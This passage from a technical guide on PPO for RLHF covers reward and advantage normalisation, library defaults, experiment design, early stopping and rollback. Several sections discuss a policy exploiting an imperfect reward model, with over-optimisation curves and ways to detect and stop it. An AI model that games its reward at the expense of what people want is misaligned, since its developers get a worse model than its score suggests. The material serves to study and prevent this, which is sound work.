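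A limit of 0.3 is very tight. If scores are normally distributed around the current mean, about 76% of them fall outside the limit and are clipped to −0.3 or 0.3. The policy then learns little more than whether a response was above or below average. This probably explains the delay, because a response that exploits the reward model for an extreme score receives no more reward than one that is slightly better than average. However, it does receive the maximum, so training still reinforces such responses.

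The third operation normalised and clipped the advantages, using statistics from each minibatch. Clipping the advantages strictly had a similar effect to clipping the reward strictly, but the limit was harder to choose. Zheng and colleagues concluded that operations on the reward and on the advantages should in theory affect PPO similarly, and recommended operating on the reward.

Their setup put advantage normalisation at some disadvantage. They used minibatches of 32, and a mean estimated from 32 independent responses is typically off by about 0.18 standard deviations. They also set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which raises the bias towards stopping twenty tokens early from 1.28 to 1.76 points in the earlier example of a critic that lags by 2.

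### Does combining them cause trouble?

Zheng and colleagues also combined operations on the reward, the advantage and the critic's loss. They report that changes to the advantage conflicted with changes to the critic's loss. Two configurations could converge, one that scaled the reward and clipped the critic's loss, and one that normalised and clipped "only the reward and advantage". They advise against mixing these methods.

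It isn't clear whether the second configuration applied both normalisations in one run or covers two separate runs. If it was one run, mixing reward and advantage normalisation worked, and the advice is stronger than the result supports. If it was two, the paper reports no successful run that combined them.

Using both normalisations could fail on the batch that jumped from a mean of 1 to a mean of 4. If the program clips the normalised scores to ±0.3, all four responses get 0.3. The critic predicts the same value for each, so subtracting the batch mean leaves four advantages of zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. With a decay of 0.99, this lasts for about 70 batches. With a limit of ±5, clipping changes only the highest score, from 5.2 to 5. The failure in this example comes from tight clipping with slowly updating statistics, and using both normalisations without tight clipping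 would be fine. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether anything like this happened in their runs.

Their final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips each batch of rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, then subtracts a KL penalty. It also trains the critic before PPO begins, clips the critic's loss, limits the overall gradient norm, keeps few old responses for reuse and adds an ordinary language-modelling loss to the policy's loss. Its combination of reward normalisation and a clipped critic loss is similar but not identical to the first of the two configurations that converged.

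PPO-max improved the answers. On English prompts about harmlessness, human annotators preferred the PPO-max policy 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. But these results are for the whole recipe, and Zheng and colleagues identify restraints on the policy as the key to stable training, so normalisation may have contributed very little.

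The evidence comparing the two normalisations is weaker still. The experiments cover one model size, mainly on a random subset of the Chinese data, and the team stopped runs once they had seen enough to compare the methods. They report training curves, without repeated seeds or human ratings for each variant, and don't test normalisation separately from clipping. The results are reasonable evidence that tight clipping delays collapse, but they do little to show that reward normalisation is better than advantage normalisation.

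### A recipe that uses both

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead list both reward normalisation and advantage normalisation over the whole distributed batch among the measures that stabilise PPO in OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy on 80,000 prompts. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the supervised model 63.5% of the time, with a standard error of 3.8 points.

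This suggests that combining the two methods doesn't generally break PPO. It doesn't show that either helped, because there is no run without them. The recipe also used a low learning rate for the policy, a higher one for the critic and only one pass over each batch, all of which could have kept training stable.

More recent experiments answer only part of the question. *REINFORCE++* compares batch and group statistics for normalising advantages in algorithms without a critic. The 2025 study by Fu and colleagues comes closer because it ran PPO on a learned reward with and without running reward normalisation. The policy over-optimised the reward model either way. We would expect this because the two methods overlap and every run normalised advantages, unless reward normalisation had changed the effective $\beta$ enough to matter. The study didn't test reward normalisation without advantage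 normalisation.

### What the libraries do by default

Many developers never make this choice explicitly, because their library makes it for them. The documentation of four widely used libraries gives these settings:

| Library | Reward normalisation | Advantage normalisation | Other relevant defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Off | No setting listed | KL coefficient 0.05, $\lambda=0.95$ |
| OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | Off, but rewards clipped to between −10 and 10 | Mean subtracted and divided by the standard deviation | KL coefficient 0.01, $\lambda=1$ |
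| trlX | No default | On | No default for the KL coefficient or $\lambda$ |
| verl | Reward model itself is off | Switch for the division in GRPO | KL loss off, one pass per batch |

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the guide to PPO in TRL, says that TRL's implementation follows the one by Huang and colleagues, which normalises advantages as a regular step. The guide also reports a test run with a 1-billion-parameter model on the same Reddit summarisation task, without reward whitening. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model. Although this is a single run, it shows that PPO can work without reward normalisation.

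OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists running reward normalisation as off by default, although the 2024 paper's example command for a 70-billion-parameter model included it. A separate option subtracts the mean advantage without dividing by the standard deviation. With the default $\lambda$ of 1, centring the advantages completely removes a uniform critic lag, whereas with TRL's 0.95 part of the lag remains.

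In trlX's *Configs*, users have to supply their own settings for reward scaling, a reference mean and standard deviation, and reward clipping. Two runs that both use trlX's PPO can therefore treat rewards quite differently. The function that computes advantages normalises them by default.

verl's *Config Explanation* describes a setup in which the user writes a reward function, such as a check on a mathematical answer, and turns on a learned reward model only if needed. A reward of 0 or 1 has a known scale, so there is less reason to normalise it. For GRPO, verl provides a setting that turns off the division by the standard deviation. AReaL, another training library, recommends the batch mean and batch standard deviation for PPO's advantages.

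A developer who uses PPO from a library often gets advantage normalisation by default and has to decide whether to add reward normalisation. These defaults aren't strong evidence about which is better, since library developers copy one another and a setting can survive because nobody has tested it. Because of these defaults, an experiment labelled "no normalisation" may still normalise the advantages.

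### Which to use

A sensible starting point is to normalise advantages per batch, centre the reward model's scores once before training, and choose $\beta$ to suit the standard deviation of those scores. Moving-average reward normalisation is worth adding if the spread of raw scores changes substantially during training, or if the critic can't fit its targets because of their size. This recommendation is based more on the arithmetic than on experiments.

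| Situation | What to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new reward model with an unfamiliar scale | Fixed mean and standard deviation from a few thousand scored responses | Makes an existing $\beta$ roughly transferable |
| The spread of scores grows and KL divergence keeps rising | Moving-average reward normalisation, or a larger $\beta$ | Strengthens the KL penalty as the spread grows |
| Scores jump after a change of reward model or task | Batch advantage normalisation, with new reward statistics and a rescaled critic | Keeps the policy's steps steady while the critic adjusts |
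| Scores within a batch are nearly equal | Subtract the mean advantage without dividing, or set a minimum standard deviation | Avoids training hard on noise |
| Very few responses per update | Reward statistics from past batches | Current-batch statistics are too noisy |
| Very large critic targets | Reward normalisation | Advantage normalisation doesn't change the targets |
| The score rises while judged quality falls | Neither; use a stronger KL penalty or a bounded reward | A rescaled score still favours the same responses |

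In the second situation, KL divergence can also be controlled more directly. OpenRLHF and trlX both offer an adaptive KL coefficient, which the program adjusts to bring KL divergence towards a target. A reward normaliser changes the penalty's weight according to the spread of scores, which is only loosely related to how far the policy has moved. The adaptive coefficient therefore makes more sense if distance from the reference model is the main concern.

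### A two-by-two test

A team that trains many policies with the same setup can run all four combinations of reward and advantage normalisation to decide which to use. The KL coefficients below assume that the initial policy's scores have a standard deviation of 2.

| | Raw advantages | Batch-normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Scores centred once | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
| Moving-average normalised scores | $\beta=0.025$ | $\beta=0.025$ |

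Halving $\beta$ in the second row gives all four runs the same initial balance between score and penalty. Without this change, the test would mostly compare a strong KL penalty with a weak one. Any limit on the critic's movement should also be halved (for example, from 0.2 to 0.1), because it is in units of reward.

The learning rate needs separate tuning in each cell, with the same number of attempts, because a rate that suits normalised advantages may be wrong for raw ones. Logging how often the gradient norm hits its cap is also useful. If this happens at nearly every step, the cap already fixes the size of the gradient, and advantage normalisation will appear to have less effect than it would without the cap.

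Three seeds per cell are too few. If all three runs with one setting fail and all three with another succeed, a split that complete would arise by chance 10% of the time, given three failures among six runs. With five seeds each, the probability is 0.8%. The two-by-two design helps because every run provides evidence about both methods, so five seeds per cell give ten runs with each method and ten without it. Reliably detecting a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 10% still takes about 20 runs with the method and 20 without it, or ten seeds per cell.

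All configurations being compared should use the same reward model, initial policy and seeds. Otherwise, a failure could come from either the reward model or PPO, as in Huang and colleagues' runs. Repeating the comparison with a second reward model would show whether the result depends on the first.

To compare quality, the team should use checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the reference model, for instance 5, 10 and 20, rather than the same number of steps. A method that only makes the policy change more slowly will look more stable at step 1,000 because the policy has moved less. Runs that collapse before reaching a given KL divergence drop out of the comparison, so the team should report the failure rate separately. Otherwise, a method that often collapses could look good because the comparison includes only its successful runs.

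The judge should be people, or a model that wasn't trained on the same preference data as the reward model. It should see each pair of answers in both orders, and the team should check whether it favours longer answers. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points for a single checkpoint. Win rates may vary more than this between seeds, so the analysis should treat each run, not each prompt, as one observation.

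If reward normalisation helps only when the advantages are raw, the two methods probably fix the same problem and one of them is enough. If it also helps with normalised advantages, a fifth condition with fixed reward statistics can help explain why. If the fixed version does just as well, the benefit comes from the critic's new scale, not from tracking the reward as it changes. If the combination does worse than either method alone, Zheng and colleagues were right to warn against mixing them, at least for that setup.

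## Stopping early, skipping updates and rolling back

Normalisation can keep the size of each update steady, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves over many updates. Rules that stop training, skip updates or undo them can limit this movement. Within one iteration, a program can end the passes over a batch early or skip a minibatch. Over a whole run, it can stop at a KL limit or keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that gives the best answers. After a collapse, it can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

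### Ending the passes over a batch

PPO often makes several passes over each batch, and clipping alone doesn't prevent the policy from moving too far during these passes. A common safeguard is to estimate the KL divergence between the policy that sampled the batch and the current policy, and to stop updating on that batch once the estimate exceeds a limit. This divergence resets to zero with each new batch, unlike the divergence from the reference model.

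```
target = 0.02
for each pass over the batch:
    for each minibatch:
        take one gradient step
    kl = average over tokens of (rho - 1 - log(rho))
    if kl > 1.5 * target:
        stop and sample a new batch
```

The threshold comes from sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That code checks once per pass, using only the last minibatch and the policy before that minibatch's step. *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* (2023) describes a check before every minibatch, which reacts sooner but also uses only one minibatch for each estimate.

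In both versions, the program stops only after taking the step that crosses the limit. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) adds that a KL estimate from the batch doesn't guarantee that the true KL divergence is within its limit. Its proof instead requires enough room under the limit for the largest possible next step before the program takes it. The proof doesn't cover a program that rejects steps based on their gradients, because this changes which updates are applied.

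Dossa, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in Proximal Policy Optimization*, studied this kind of stopping and a more conservative variant with rollback. They found that PPO is sensitive to the number of update passes per iteration and that both rules reduce this sensitivity by adjusting the number during training. They suggest early stopping as a convenient alternative to tuning that number.

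The threshold needs tuning. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) trained simulated robots with PPO at four thresholds, using three seeds per threshold. The table shows average scores with standard errors.

| KL threshold | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,475 ± 114 | 664 ± 94 | 295 ± 78 |
| 0.02 | 2,922 ± 756 | 3,281 ± 339 | 2,142 ± 28 |
| 0.04 | 2,166 ± 346 | 1,204 ± 188 | 823 ± 89 |
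| 0.08 | 1,355 ± 56 | 1,454 ± 254 | 406 ± 34 |

A threshold of 0 probably means no early stopping, since its scores are close to or below those at the loosest threshold. On Ant, doubling the threshold from 0.02 to 0.04 cut the score by more than half. The paper proposes a competing method that is less sensitive to this setting, which left little reason to search for PPO settings that tolerate a looser threshold. *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* reports better results from PPO on other control tasks, using a stopping rule with one threshold and a formula that relates the threshold to the number of batches collected. It concludes that many reported improvements over PPO came largely from poorly performing PPO baselines.

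The threshold can also apply to the importance ratios directly. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) stops when the ratios deviate from 1 by more than 0.25 on average. On continuous control tasks, this consistently beat stopping at a KL divergence of 0.01 or 0.05. The advantage over 0.05 may come from noise in the KL estimate. If the program averages $-\log\rho$ to estimate KL divergence, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the small remainder is hard to measure on one minibatch. A stricter limit probably doesn't explain the advantage, because if log-ratios are roughly normally distributed, an average deviation of 0.25 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.05.

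These thresholds come from robotics and don't transfer directly to language models. A KL divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to about 1 over a 53-token summary and 20 over a 1,000-token answer, so a stopping rule has to specify whether it limits the KL per token or the total over the response. Early stopping also has no effect if a run makes only one gradient step per batch, because there are no later steps on that batch to skip.

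More importantly, this rule can miss slow drift that adds up over a run. In one failed run by Huang and colleagues, the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50 from the reference model. Even if the updates moved the policy in unrelated directions, reaching that total required a KL divergence of only about 0.0005 per token in each iteration, one-fortieth of a 0.02 threshold.

### Skipping a minibatch and restoring weights

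Haque and colleagues used two further safeguards in their small-model study. The program skipped any minibatch whose average probability ratio exceeded 5. If an update made any weight infinite or invalid, the program restored the last saved weights and reset the optimiser's running averages.

```
saved = copy of the trainable weights
for each minibatch:
    if average(rho) > 5:
        skip this minibatch
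    take one gradient step
    if any weight is NaN or infinite:
        restore saved; reset Adam's averages
    else:
        saved = copy of the trainable weights
```

The average ratio can hide large changes in individual tokens' probabilities. If half the tokens have a ratio of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the average is 1, although every token is well outside the clipping interval. A single token can also dominate the average. In a minibatch of 200 tokens, one with a ratio of just over 800 raises the average above 5 even if all the others are at 1. The rule therefore mainly detects a few extreme tokens, which are often a sign of wrong probabilities. Logging the average distance from 1 and the largest ratio as well helps to distinguish these cases.

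The effect of skipping minibatches also depends on which policy is in the ratio's denominator. If it is the policy that sampled the batch, the ratio returns to 1 with each new batch and training continues. Haque and colleagues define the ratio relative to the supervised model from before PPO, so it would never reset. Once the policy had moved far enough from that model, the program would still generate and score responses, but it would skip every minibatch and the policy would stop learning.

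That definition also conflicts with their adaptive KL coefficient, which is adjusted to keep the average KL divergence near 6 per token. An average log-ratio of 6 implies an average ratio of at least $e^6$, or about 400, so the limit of 5 would stop training long before the policy reached the target. The program probably uses the ordinary importance ratio, or measures KL divergence per response.

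All fifteen of their training runs finished, each with a perplexity within 15% of the supervised model's. The ablation doesn't show how much either safeguard contributed, because it didn't remove them one at a time. Skipping updates doesn't always prevent a crash. In the Hugging Face forum post, the run crashed despite the library's limit of 10 on the average ratio.

A run can also finish without improving the policy. Only three of the fifteen runs significantly raised the reward model's score, and a fourth significantly lowered it, by 1.04. The score can fall while all the weights are finite, so restoring weights only after a numerical failure can't prevent such a drop.

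### How far to optimise an imperfect reward

Over-optimisation is a reason to stop even a numerically stable run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when it sets in. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because the measurements would have required a large number of human judgements.

The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one always counted as the preferred response. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 such comparisons, set aside 10% for validation, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, to maximise a proxy's score. The gold model also scored the policy's responses during training, but PPO never used these scores. Most runs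 had no KL penalty.

The gold score first rose and then fell as PPO continued. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the initial policy, a good fit was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gold score, shifted so that the initial policy averages 0 and scaled so that the gold scores have a variance of 1. $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are constants fitted to the data, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. The curve probably doesn't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

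The best stopping point is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\text{RL}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}} - 1\right).$$

This is a maximum because the second derivative, $-\beta_{\text{RL}}/d$, is negative. The gold score there is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$.

With made-up values of $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=0.6$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.24$, the gold score peaks at 1.08, where $d^*=e^{1.5}=4.48$ and the KL divergence is about 20. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The last column is based on an assumed peak at step 1,000.

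| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.91 | 500 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.02 | 710 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.08 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 0.99 | 1,410 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 0.66 | 2,000 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0 | 2,720 |

The gold score is fairly flat near its peak. At a distance of $c\,d^*$, it is $c\,(1-\log c)$ times its maximum, whatever the two constants are. Stopping at half the best KL divergence loses about 5% of the possible gain, stopping at twice the best loses about 8%, and stopping at four times the best loses 39%. Stopping somewhat too early is therefore safer than stopping much too late.

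The location of the peak depends more on the size of the reward model than on the size of the policy. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model, they could keep $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ constant, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In the worked case, lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.24 to 0.20 raises the best KL divergence from 20 to 55. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, by contrast, reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

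Two judged checkpoints early in a run are enough to fit the curve and predict the peak, because $R/d$ is a straight line in $\log d$, but the prediction is sensitive to errors in the scores. In the worked case, if a team judges the checkpoints at KL divergences of 5 and 10 and the second score is wrong by 0.05, the predicted optimum moves from 20 to about 12 or 44, depending on the direction of the error. With human judgements, it is usually better to keep measuring until quality has clearly stopped improving.

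Gao and colleagues also considered updating the reward model with new comparisons during training. If the two constants stay the same and the distances from $k$ equal rounds add up, the final score rises by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$. Two rounds would then double both the best distance and the score reached there. They didn't test this, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

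### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues repeated PPO with different KL penalties and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, so they compare its effect to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

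Some later experiments are consistent with parts of this. In Fu and colleagues' runs, a larger KL coefficient also limited over-optimisation. Wu and colleagues got slightly higher reward from larger coefficients at the same KL divergence, which matches what Gao and colleagues saw for the proxy score.

The comparison with early stopping seems not to hold when a weak penalty makes PPO unstable. Lin and colleagues' policies that collapsed early would still have done worse than the policy trained with a coefficient of 0.05, even if they had been stopped sooner. Zheng and colleagues also saw KL divergence fall again later in a run with a penalty, which stopping can't achieve. But both teams measured the reward model's score and the stability of training, while Gao and colleagues' claim is about the gold score at a given KL divergence. A direct test would compare human judgements at the same KL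 divergence across several coefficients.

Using a simulated judge also limits how far the result applies to people. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may make correlated mistakes, so a gold model could miss flaws that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out the problem that people's judgements can fail to reflect what they want.

### Choosing a checkpoint in a real run

A real run has no gold model, so its stopping rule needs a substitute. One option is to have people or an independent language model judge answers to held-out prompts at regular intervals. Another is to use a second reward model that PPO doesn't train against, ideally one trained on different comparisons. If the first model's score keeps rising while the second's falls, the policy is probably exploiting the first. A second model trained on the same data requires no additional comparisons but may share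 the first one's mistakes.

```
budget = 20          # KL per response, from earlier runs
patience = 3
best = quality of the initial policy; keep it
for each checkpoint, e.g. every 50 iterations:
    if KL to the reference model > budget: stop
    q = judged quality on 500 held-out prompts
    if q > best:
        best = q; keep this checkpoint; worse = 0
    else:
        worse = worse + 1
        if worse == patience: stop
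use the checkpoint kept last
```

The values here are starting points. The KL limit depends on the reward model, the length of responses and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Picking the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 5.9, so a limit from best-of-$n$ experiments would probably stop PPO too soon.

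The chosen checkpoint also tends to look better than it is. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each win rate had an independent error of 2.2 percentage points, the highest of the ten win rates would be about 3.4 points too high on average. Judging the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts corrects this.

An adaptive KL coefficient can hold a run near a KL limit without ending it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes the version from the first work on RLHF for language models:

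$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,\Big(1 + 0.1\,\operatorname{clip}\big(D/D^* - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\big)\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the current KL divergence from the reference model and $D^*$ is the target. This way, runs with different seeds end at about the same KL divergence, which makes them easier to compare. However, the coefficient can change by at most 2% per update. Doubling it therefore takes at least 35 updates, which is fast enough to correct gradual drift but too slow to stop an abrupt collapse.

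A policy can also lose abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. Lin and colleagues found that translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as the reward rose during rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a policy on its own highest-scoring responses. Model averaging, which mixes the weights from before and after training, retained more of these abilities than early checkpoints did at the same reward. It also gave a better trade-off between reward and these abilities than a stronger KL penalty in PPO. A team that stops early only to preserve other abilities therefore has reason to try averaging first.

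### Abandoning a run during a search

A search over settings needs a different kind of stopping rule, because its purpose is to spend less time on bad settings. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ended a trial if one of these conditions held for five steps in a row:

- the KL divergence rose by more than 15%
- the training reward fell by more than 10%
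- the training reward stayed at zero.

They used GRPO on tasks with checkable answers and tried most settings on a small model before training the larger one. On grade-school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 88.17% accuracy with the full method and 86.35% without early stopping. Both had a 48-hour limit, so early stopping presumably helped by leaving time to try more settings. The gain of 1.8 points is small, given that each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the sampling of the 1,320 test problems alone. Randomness in the search and the training adds further uncertainty.

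These thresholds need changes for PPO with a learned reward. KL divergence starts at zero, so its percentage increase is large at first even in a healthy run. If the KL grows with the square of the number of steps, it rises by more than 15% at every step until about step 14, and the first condition would end the run at step 6. A fixed KL limit, or a delay before the rule takes effect, would avoid this.

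The reward condition has a similar problem because a learned reward has no natural zero. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 is a 50% drop, but if the reward model gave every response 3 more points, the same fall would be only 3%. Moving-average normalisation makes this worse by keeping the average near zero. The rule should use raw scores and an absolute drop, such as half the standard deviation of the initial policy's scores.

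### Restarting after a collapse

Lin and colleagues saved their models at every PPO iteration so they could go back to an earlier version after a collapse. They borrowed the idea from PaLM, a large language model whose developers returned to an earlier checkpoint when the loss spiked.

```
after a collapse at iteration n:
    load the policy from iteration n - 3
    create a new critic
    train only the critic for 1 iteration
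    resume PPO
```

Training tended to collapse again after another 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the policy had reached a much higher reward. The restart therefore extended training without removing the cause of the collapse. The higher reward was the reward model's score, so some of the gain could be over-optimisation.

The second collapse suggests that damage to the old critic's weights wasn't the whole problem, since the new critic didn't start from those weights. But the new critic could still have contributed, because one iteration is little time to train it. In the mathematics runs of Yuan and colleagues, 100 steps of critic training worked much better than 50.

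Going back three iterations may also be too little. In Wang and colleagues' Frozen Lake game, the spread of rewards fell 50 steps before the average reward did, so a restart from just before the drop in average reward would have loaded a policy that was already deteriorating. It makes more sense to return to a checkpoint from before the first warning sign and change a setting such as the learning rate or the KL coefficient. The optimiser's running averages should come from the same checkpoint or be reset. If they still include the huge gradients from the collapse, Adam's steps will be too small for a long time.

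### Does stopping hide a fault?

A developer who always keeps the best checkpoint may never find out why the later ones were bad. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compares runs with different inference engines. Stopping the mismatched run before its reward fell would have produced a usable policy but hidden the mismatch, and matching the probabilities led to a much higher reward. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs, accuracy fell from the start, so early stopping could at best have returned the policy that PPO began with.

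Fixing every bug in the program wouldn't remove the need to stop training early. Lambert attributes over-optimisation to the reward being at best a proxy for what people want. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO kept raising the proxy score, as a correct program should, while the gold score fell.

The next step depends on why training stopped. If a run often skips minibatches or restores earlier weights, the developer should check the token probabilities, the number format and the critic before relying on the result. If judged quality peaks at about the same KL divergence across seeds and learning rates, over-optimisation is the more likely cause, and a better reward model will probably help more than further changes to PPO.
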